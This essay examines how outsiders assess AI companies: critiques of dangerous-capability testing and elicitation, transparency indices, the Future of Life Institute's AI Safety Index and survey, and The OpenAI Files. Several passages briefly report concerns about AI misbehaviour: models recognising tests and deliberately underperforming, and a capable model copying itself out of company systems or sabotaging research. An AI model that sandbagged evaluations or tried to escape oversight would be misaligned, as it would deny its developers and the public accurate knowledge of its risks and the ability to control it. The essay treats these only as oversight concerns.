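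He accepted that the scores Google DeepMind reported on hacking tests were low enough to suggest that its model was safe. But the company hadn't said what score would worry it, and he thought better testing might well have shown the model to be dangerous.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, separately examined the same three companies' biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* puts the share of automatically graded question-and-answer tests at about 40% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind. Models quickly reach the top scores on such tests, and it is unclear what the scores imply about real weapons. Epoch AI nevertheless judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism, since a company can take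 a sensible precaution with one model and still explain poorly why another doesn't need it.

One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds in the comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The reader argued that current tests require little long-term memory, so a model may beat experts on them and still be of limited use in a long project. If so, a company should set very high thresholds before it calls a model dangerous. But the reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning, as Stein-Perlman had asked it to.

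### How hard the companies tried

A low score on a danger test is reassuring only if the testers got the best performance they could out of the model. AI researchers call this elicitation. Testers may have to give the model suitable tools, let it reason before it answers, fix formatting errors and allow several attempts. Someone determined to misuse the model would do all of this, so testers who skip it will underestimate what the model can do.

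Test scores depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will usually fail if it gets a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. It later gave its models one attempt on tests of AI research ability. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on such a test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72.

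Stein-Perlman found another warning sign by comparing Anthropic's figures with METR's. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the preceding version. METR had earlier measured 51% for the older version. Either Anthropic had tested its models badly or the two organisations had measured different things.

Anthropic had said in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation. He thought Anthropic should have mentioned METR's figure and said how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation. But he conceded that METR's way of reporting results was complicated, that he hadn't investigated it, and that Anthropic might have had a good reason. The comparison is a good reason to question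 Anthropic about the gap, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic's tests were poor.

The evidence against Meta is stronger because other researchers repeated its work. Meta had reported low scores on a set of hacking tests and concluded that language models in their current form were unlikely to disrupt computer security. When these researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman objected that Meta's tests could not have shown that the model was safe, though he did not think it was actually dangerous.

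Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they looked bad, and that nobody can analyse elicitation systematically from public information. He also noted that he had heard Google DeepMind's models got at least ten attempts on hacking tests. The number of attempts bears directly on his criticism, but Google DeepMind had not disclosed it.

Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered. He expected test results to have little effect on companies' decisions about training, safeguards or release. If he is right, better reports would inform the public but do little to make the companies more careful.

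### When companies say the safeguards are enough

When companies changed what they said about biology, the claims an outsider had to check also changed. A company that admits a model may be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work. They must stop customers from extracting dangerous help and stop thieves from copying the model's weights and running it without protection. Later in 2025, Stein-Perlman assessed both kinds of safeguard at the four companies that had made this admission.

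He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence on preventing misuse by customers. Both relied on classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. But he thought the evidence fell short of a full argument for safety, and he couldn't tell whether the safeguards were always on. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked.

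xAI said that it used "filters" and that its model refused almost all harmful requests even without them. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow. In this case an outsider could check a safety claim against the product itself, which is much better evidence than wording alone.

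Using a company's product doesn't show how well the company protects its models from theft. Stein-Perlman judged the companies' security claims on a scale from the research institute RAND, whose highest level, SL5, would protect against states. He thought current models needed SL3, enough to stop criminal groups. Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which he found believable but inadequate. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk without saying which attackers it could resist. He found xAI's claim to be safe from non-state attackers very implausible.

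Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but its security standard did not require protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman thought this exception covered many people, any of whom a hacker might target. Anthropic had added it just before the standard took effect, and he presumed that the company could not have met the standard otherwise. The timing is on the public record, but he was guessing at the motive, and an insider who had worked on the company's security could say whether he was right.

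### How much there is to read

This kind of criticism depends on what companies publish. Stein-Perlman could find the gap in OpenAI's argument about o3 because OpenAI had released its test results. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but released no results, so there was no argument to examine.

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure across the industry since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company discloses well enough. The items include training data, water use, risk tests, outside evaluators and whistleblower policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator,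 scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group.

Part of the fall reflects changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points without disclosing less. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit their own reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Those that do tend to score higher, and in 2025 the researchers had to compile Anthropic's initial report themselves.

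Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the larger companies, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. These differences are more informative than the average because all four companies were scored on the same new indicators, although Anthropic's missing report makes its figure harder to compare.

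Wan and colleagues also support Stein-Perlman's complaint about test reports. They found that companies usually publish the results of their risk tests but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A high score on the index still doesn't measure whether a model is safe, since a company can be open about poor safeguards.

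Eight authors took a year to produce the index. They used AI agents to help search for disclosures by six of the companies, but found that the agents could not replace human researchers, who checked every item the agents retrieved.

### Dependence on one person

Stein-Perlman had far fewer resources. At the launch, he said he was spending most of his time on the project, wanted to find an institution to host it, and might mostly drop it depending on the response. A month later, he started a list of companies' promises, and in *AI companies' commitments* (2024) he wrote that he intended to keep it up to date.

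Stein-Perlman published 20 issues of the project's newsletter. According to a directory entry for him, the most recent was a September 2025 piece on companies' policy advocacy, which was nine months old when the directory recorded it. By then the scorecard was also badly out of date, and it still covers no models or policies that appeared after July 2025.

Running AI Lab Watch alone affected what Stein-Perlman covered as well as how long the project lasted. In July 2024 he announced a page listing cases in which labs had misled people or broken their word. A reader of *New page* (2024) asked whether Google DeepMind's short entry meant that it had behaved better or that he heard more gossip from the San Francisco Bay Area, where he lived. Stein-Perlman replied that readers could infer a little from the entry's length, but warned that people around him knew more about Anthropic. He also said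 that OpenAI and Anthropic made more public commitments than other companies, so they had more to break. An institution with staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, might have produced a different list.

A lone critic is also easy to ignore. When Stein-Perlman called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" in 2025, he reported that the company had not replied. He could publish quickly and bluntly because he had no board or funder to satisfy, but when he stopped, there was no colleague to continue the work.

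Nobody is known to have taken over the scorecard or the companion site, but parts of the work have continued elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute reused his tracker of companies' safety research. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM reporting standard. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out important facts about the evaluators, such as their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

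Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since extended this kind of criticism to tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. It argues that companies overstate the reliability of these tests in system cards, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested and deliberately perform worse. Redwood has more technical expertise and more staff than Stein-Perlman had, but it has not taken on his routine of checking each leading company's latest report and publishing the faults in one place.

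## Company surveys and expert graders: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute divides up the kind of work Stein-Perlman did alone. For its AI Safety Index, staff collect the evidence, companies can add to it by answering a survey, and outside experts assign the grades. The survey lets the institute ask about practices that no public document describes. The first edition came out in November 2024 and covered six companies. Three more editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

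### From evidence to grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers internal and external tests for dangerous capabilities. Current harms (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. Safety frameworks (4) uses SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers do the grading. Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information sharing (10) covers openness, voluntary commitments and lobbying on AI regulation.

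For each domain, staff wrote a grading sheet with their findings on every company for every indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant laws, including SB 53 and Chinese rules on AI. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because they take their lead from regulators, and the institute wanted reviewers to know this before they marked a company down for saying little.

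Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley; Sharon Li, who studies machine learning reliability at the University of Wisconsin-Madison; and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The institute describes what each letter means in each domain. In governance, for instance, a B means defined roles and accountability with minor gaps, while a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting problems. But the institute doesn't set weights for the indicators, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing and another mainly on legal structure.

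The institute converts the letter grades to numbers and averages them. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. If three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for governance, its score in that domain would be 2.43, the average of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Every domain counts equally, so an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with few indicators. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four in governance would make up about 4% of the overall score and each of the ten in information sharing less than 2%. Three of the governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so together they would make up about an eighth of a company's score, a much larger share than in SaferAI's ratings.

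The institute publishes the grading sheets and quotes some of the reviewers' comments, but it keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence and the final grade, but they can't see how any reviewer got from one to the other, as they can with SaferAI's marks. A C might mean that everyone gave a C or that the reviewers split between B and D. The reviewers did disagree about governance at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

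### The grades

No company earned more than a C+ overall. Three scored above 2, Meta scored 1.32, and the other five scored below 1.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
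| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, where six companies failed. Reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the three for controlling the systems these companies are trying to build. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers still scored the three above the rest, mainly for publishing relevant research and supporting outside researchers.

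The institute says OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of danger and worked with more outside testers. It still received only a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company had run an uplift experiment on the flagship model the institute considered, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its tests.

Reviewers went furthest beyond company documents when grading current harms. OpenAI's models were among the best on safety benchmarks, but reviewers also considered lawsuits alleging that its chatbot had contributed to users' suicides. xAI failed after reports of child sexual abuse material made with its Grok model. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than reviewers expected and received a C-, its best grade.

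Reviewers often had almost nothing to grade for the lowest-ranked companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework, although Z.ai and Mistral promised one at the Seoul summit.

### What the companies disclosed in the survey

The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. It reports 35 questions in its description of the method, but the published form has 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing, three on internal deployment and nine on other safety practices. Most are multiple choice with room for comments, and companies may skip any question. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

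The institute publishes the replies and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so companies share only what they are willing to let competitors and critics read. The survey still produced several facts that a reader of frameworks and system cards would have missed.

Google DeepMind hasn't published its whistleblowing policy, but institute staff could assess it from the company's survey answers. They scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company protects people who investigate a complaint. Google averaged 5.6, just below Anthropic's 5.7 and above the 5.4 for OpenAI's published policy. Google's score is useful, but it depends on the company's description of a document that outsiders can't read. Every company did badly on checking whether its system works. None got any marks for tracking outcomes,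 such as how often people who reported a problem suffered retaliation.

In its survey response, OpenAI said that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered four of the five listed kinds of concern: illegal acts, violations of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to lower safety standards. It did not tick the fifth, misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, which insiders are especially well placed to notice. Institute staff gave OpenAI's policy 2 out of 10 on a similar item, on which Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10. An OpenAI employee who thinks the company has misled the public may still be protected if the statement was also illegal.

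The institute also asked whether employment or exit agreements could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI replied that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports within the company or to regulators. It said it had no non-disparagement clauses except where the company and an employee had agreed not to criticise each other.

A survey would probably not have replaced the leak to Vox in 2024, because OpenAI could have skipped the question. But a public answer gives later insiders a specific claim to disprove. If OpenAI brought back a secret gag clause, a single leaked contract would show that its answer was no longer true.

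The new questions on outside testing concern money and control. OpenAI listed the American and British governments' testing institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. The list did not include Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, three specialist organisations that had also tested its model, though OpenAI said they had no ties to its governance. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers but never makes payment depend on their conclusions. Z.ai had commissioned no independent testing.

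OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said they had the final say over what their system cards include about outside tests. At OpenAI, testers also need approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI noted that METR had published under this arrangement and had said the company's review did not change its conclusions. That one case is reassuring, but testers who accept such terms still depend on the company's goodwill. The companies set these terms instead of promising not to interfere, a promise SaferAI found in no framework.

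The institute asked whether outside testers had finished before or after broad internal deployment, which it defined as many teams having access for normal use. OpenAI chose "after", which may be the most revealing answer in the survey. The institute wrote in its report that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but another company chose "before" in the published answers.

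The timing matters because some dangers don't depend on public release. OpenAI wrote in the same survey that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. It said it was monitoring its internal coding agents for such behaviour and speeding up work on safeguards. But outside testers can't inform the decision to let staff use a model widely if they finish after it has been made. The institute advised OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use.

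In a similar but smaller case, Google DeepMind volunteered that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release. The summary in the model card did not mention these changes, so someone who read only the card could not have known that the tested and released models differed.

Survey answers can also show whether a practice is missing or merely unwritten. OpenAI answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. The institute therefore no longer has to guess whether such a policy exists, though OpenAI may still have legal duties to report.

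### How to read a change of grade

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C+ in December 2025 for a score of 2.31 and a C in July 2026 for a score of 2.28. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a C is worth 2.0, so the July score is much closer to a C+. The grades make sense only if the institute rounds down to the next grade. Alibaba Cloud's December result fits this rule, since its score of 0.98, just short of the 1.0 needed for a D, received a D-.

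The institute applied the rule inconsistently in its report. Its table gives OpenAI a C, but the text introducing the results still lists 2.28 as a C+.

Rounding to the nearest grade would change several of the results. OpenAI would keep its C+ and Anthropic would rise to a B-. xAI and DeepSeek would each receive a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail. The institute presents the three failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. The low scores may well support that view, but the finding of one failure in each region depends on how the institute rounds.

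OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is also small enough to come from a few slightly harsher marks. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, each company would have received 42 grades. Lowering one grade by a single step, usually 0.3, would reduce the overall score by about 0.007, so four such changes would account for the fall. But some reviewers graded only some domains, and with three reviewers per domain, two changes would be enough.

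The panel also shrank from eight members to seven, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley left and Trager joined. The institute added the indicators on serious incidents and military use, which raised the number in current harms from seven to nine.

OpenAI's total stayed steady, but its grades in individual areas changed more. It fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in information sharing, but rose slightly in current harms and existential safety. It took the lead in risk assessment although its own grade fell, because Anthropic's also fell from a B. It is unclear from the grades alone whether both companies tested their latest models less well or the panel became stricter.

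xAI's fall, from 1.17 to 0.65, is about seventeen times as large as OpenAI's. To produce it, every reviewer would have had to mark xAI more than one and a half steps lower, on average, in every domain. One new reviewer could hardly account for that. Most of the change came from governance, where xAI went from D to F, and information sharing, where it went from C to D. The reports about Grok's images did not change its letter for current harms, since it already had an F there.

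Even so, xAI's fall may not be entirely due to its own conduct. DeepSeek's score fell slightly further, from 1.02 to 0.47, and Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's also fell. DeepSeek and Z.ai both dropped from D to F in governance, although the institute's sheet records no whistleblower dispute or retaliation at either company. The reviewers seem more likely to have judged silence more harshly than to have responded to new misconduct. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.3 points on average. If the panel became that much stricter with the weaker companies, that would explain more than half of xAI's fall, though three companies are a small sample for such a correction.

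The survey may also have affected the rankings. In both editions, the five companies that answered it took the first five places. xAI answered only in 2025 and fell from fourth to seventh in 2026, while Meta answered only in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but at equal weights it can add only about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. Answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. On whistleblowing policy, for example, a company gets 0 for any item on which staff have no information. Companies with better practices may also be more likely to answer, because they have more reason to describe them. Meta published a fuller framework and did more testing between the two editions, so answering the survey does not fully explain its rise.

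### What the institute cannot check

The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given what is at stake. The survey doesn't remove the problem. For example, OpenAI said that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers without management's approval, but an outsider would need case files or employee testimony to find out whether those staff have ever done so.

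Google DeepMind's answer about the changes to Gemini shows how much the institute depends on careful self-reporting. The company chose the multiple-choice option saying it had described all later changes in the model's documentation, but its comment said the model card summary had not mentioned them, so the chosen option alone would have misled readers. Google pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship under its safety framework.

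The institute's staff can also make mistakes when they pass companies' answers on to reviewers. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet listed implementation as still in progress. Reviewers received the survey results along with the sheets, so they could have noticed the difference. Publishing all the material at least lets outsiders find such errors.

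Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights from theft, so the institute doesn't assess that spending and instead looks at how they test for hacking risks. Companies with excellent and poor security could therefore get the same grade. The institute says it has difficulty telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

Safety culture is also hard to see from outside, and the index depends on insiders to assess it. Meta scored 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, not far behind the leaders. But reviewers marked it down for its conduct towards Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. For xAI, the sheet cites internal documents leaked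 to Business Insider about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train its model.

The institute credits investigative journalism with revealing practices companies had not disclosed. Much of that journalism began with insiders who were willing to talk or leak. The index brings this evidence to a wider audience and compares it across companies, but a governance grade based only on policies and survey answers would have made Meta look better than its record warranted.

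The harm grades have a different weakness, because benchmarks measure how a model answers prepared questions, whereas real harm may develop over months of conversation or spread through a school system. The institute treats good benchmark results as a minimum and says it probably understates the extent of harm. Anything that came to light after 3 June 2026 also had to wait for the next edition.

### Is the panel independent?

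Companies do not grade themselves in the index, but the institute is not neutral on AI policy. Axios pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Russell issued his own warnings at a UN conference in Geneva around the time the index was published. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's website.

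Sneha Revanur, one of the reviewers, is president of Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin has accused OpenAI of intimidation. The institute says it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest. That may be true if a conflict means a financial stake, but many readers would also count a public quarrel between a reviewer's organisation and a company she may be grading. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the quarrel affected any of them.

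It probably didn't affect OpenAI's rank. Suppose one of the seven reviewers had marked the company a full letter too low in every domain. Correcting this would raise its score by about 0.14, to 2.42, and it would still come second. A shared outlook across the panel is harder to correct for. Reviewers who all regard loss of control as a serious danger will fail a company with no plan to prevent it, while someone who thinks the danger is remote would not. This lowers the grades more than it changes the order of the companies, since the same expectations apply to all of them.

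The choice of indicators raises a similar problem. Under information sharing, the institute records whether companies have endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute argues that endorsement, especially by a company's leaders, publicly commits them to restraint. But a company could be open about its risks and careful with its models and still believe that a ban is unworkable. The indicator measures agreement with a policy that many people who work on AI safety dispute.

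The statement seems to have made little difference to the grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed it and the company answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud and xAI did neither, yet all three got a D for information sharing. No leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed, though a few employees did, and those companies still earned the highest grades in the domain.

The grading scale may matter more. To fit the institute's description of an A for information sharing, a company must publicly advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, including in legislation. A company that disclosed everything but opposed new laws would not qualify. Lobbying is worth examining, because a company that asks for regulation in speeches and resists it in private is misleading the public. But openness and political position are different things, and the institute could grade them separately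 so that readers who disagree with its politics could ignore the political grade.

In the institute's defence, its staff do not assign the letter grades. They apply the same search methods to every company, prefer primary sources, and publish the evidence reviewers saw. The panel is also more varied than its best-known members suggest. Li's research is technical, and Trager advises companies as well as governments. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

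These safeguards help, but the institute's staff still choose the indicators and companies, write the sheets, and score the quality of whistleblowing policies themselves. The institute could address much of the remaining doubt by publishing each reviewer's grades without names, to show how far the panel agreed. It could also recruit a few reviewers who are less worried about catastrophic risk. If they gave similar grades to the other reviewers, the results would be much harder to dismiss as the opinion of campaigners.

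Mistral, which came last, is the only company known to have objected publicly to this edition. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt its open-weight models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself dangerous, and that models open to outside scrutiny are a check on that danger.

Some of this is fair, since the institute grades companies on protecting safeguards from later modification, which is very hard once anyone can download a model. But the institute also gives credit for open weights, which its sheets list as a form of deep access for outside researchers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek release open models too, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Releasing weights also doesn't explain why Mistral had not answered the survey or published the safety framework it promised in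 Seoul.

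## Compiling documents and testimony: The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that builds a case about one company, whereas scorecards compare several on the same criteria. It covers OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, its record on transparency and safety, and its leaders' conflicts of interest.

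Tyler Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month on the report, according to Field's Verge article on the launch, *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The report is more than 50 pages long. It draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's 2025 press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest*.

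The OpenAI Files doesn't grade OpenAI or show whether Anthropic or Google behaves any better. But because the two groups focused on one company, they could follow it over ten years and include matters that don't fit well in a scorecard, such as Altman's private investments.

Johnston told Field that this was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions, but the writing is less neutral than that. On the front page, the two groups call the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". They also quote three former leaders who criticised Altman or the company, but nobody defending him, although employees revolted en masse when the board fired him in November 2023. The evidence may be sound, but the people who selected it wanted OpenAI to change.

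The OpenAI Files proposed reforms under the headings of responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. It called on OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, put its founding mission first and accept stronger oversight of its past commitments.

### Where three of the claims come from

The claim about investors' profits did not require an inside source. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that was meant to benefit humanity. The two groups wrote that OpenAI planned to remove this cap.

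The OpenAI Files supports its account of the restructuring with OpenAI's own statements. In March 2019 the company promised to put its mission ahead of returns for investors. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Such a corporation is a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Both announcements were public, but few people would have compared them.

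OpenAI had changed its plan again by the time the Files appeared. It had originally intended to make the for-profit company independent, but in May 2025 it said the nonprofit would keep control (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). The two groups acknowledged this but argued that the nonprofit's board could still lose much of its authority, which was a prediction rather than a documented fact. The attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring seem to have taken the risk seriously. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, they required the new company's directors to consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security issues.

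The claim that senior colleagues distrusted Altman came entirely from insiders. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said she was not comfortable with him leading the company to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people at most work). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, said Altman shouldn't "have the finger on the button for AGI".

The Files cite The Atlantic for both quotations. Nolan traces them to an article there by the journalist Karen Hao and adds that Murati was speaking to staff in 2023. Someone at the company therefore had to pass on what was said before Hao could report it and Johnston could collect it. The quotations are good evidence that two very senior people distrusted Altman, but they don't show what he did to cause it.

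Some of that evidence may be in messages that the public still cannot read. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to persuade the board that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, should not run the company. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. An outside archivist could have preserved them only if a recipient had kept a copy and shared it.

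The claim about Altman's investments lies between these two. Altman owns stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and he could gain if OpenAI gave them good terms. The two groups assembled what Field calls their "best guess" at his portfolio. Their sources for the Files as a whole included corporate disclosures and press reports, and at least one large holding was on public record. When Reddit went public in 2024, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed that his stake in the company was worth more than $600 million.

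A court document made it possible to check this guess eleven months after the Files appeared. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's lawyer, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, showed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI.

| Company | Among the examples Field gave from the Files | Altman's stake at the end of 2025, as Reuters reported it |
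|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | Yes | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe (financial software) | Yes | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | Yes | $258 million |
| Reddit | Yes | Already sold |
| Cerebras (computer chips) | No | $3.2 million |
| Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio | No | On the list, no value given |
| Rewind AI and Rain AI | Yes | Not mentioned |

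The guess was good, since Field's examples include the three largest stakes Reuters reported, worth about $2.6 billion together. The differences don't prove the Files were wrong. Field gave only examples, and the two groups also counted companies that might only have discussed a deal with OpenAI, which could explain why Rewind AI and Rain AI are missing from the court's list.

The court document added the size of Altman's stakes. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake there is tiny compared with his $1.7 billion stake in Helion, so someone who knew only the names might have worried about the wrong company. Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion and that the board approved the final terms of OpenAI's deal with Reddit. But he also testified that he had asked the board to explore working with Helion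 and had vouched for the deal, so he had some influence before he stepped aside.

The Files therefore documented the profit cap, and much about the investments, without needing an insider, but depended on insiders for the judgments of Altman's character. The two groups also relied on Vox's sources for OpenAI's secret exit agreement, which they documented by quoting Vox's reporting. Nolan notes that the press had already published much of what they collected.

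Compiling this material was still useful because a lawmaker or a new employee could find the concerns in one place instead of searching years of newspaper articles and social media posts. The two groups also charted OpenAI's original, current and proposed structures, although they had to guess at parts of the current one.

The citations understate how much the Files owe to insiders. The Files also drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and other people close to the company, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, though the two groups' front page in one place describes the subject as "publicly documented concerns". It is unclear how much of the published text came from these conversations rather than from public material they helped Johnston find or check.

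OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. It is not known to have disputed any particular claim in the Files, and no corrections to them are known. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that the claims are accurate, since a company may prefer not to draw attention to its critics.

### What a court could compel

Before a civil trial, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other in a process called discovery. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. His case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026 and made public internal material that Johnston could not have found by searching.

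The exhibits included emails going back to 2015, photographs and corporate documents, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The Files had raised the problem that OpenAI's leaders stood to gain from its success, and his testimony showed how large that gain could be for one of the people Musk accused of straying from the mission.

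The two groups had argued in the Files that investors were pressing OpenAI to change its structure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) later described planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft set a target of a $92 billion return on its early investments in OpenAI, roughly seven times the $13 billion or so it had invested by then. The documents don't prove that Microsoft pressed OpenAI to restructure.

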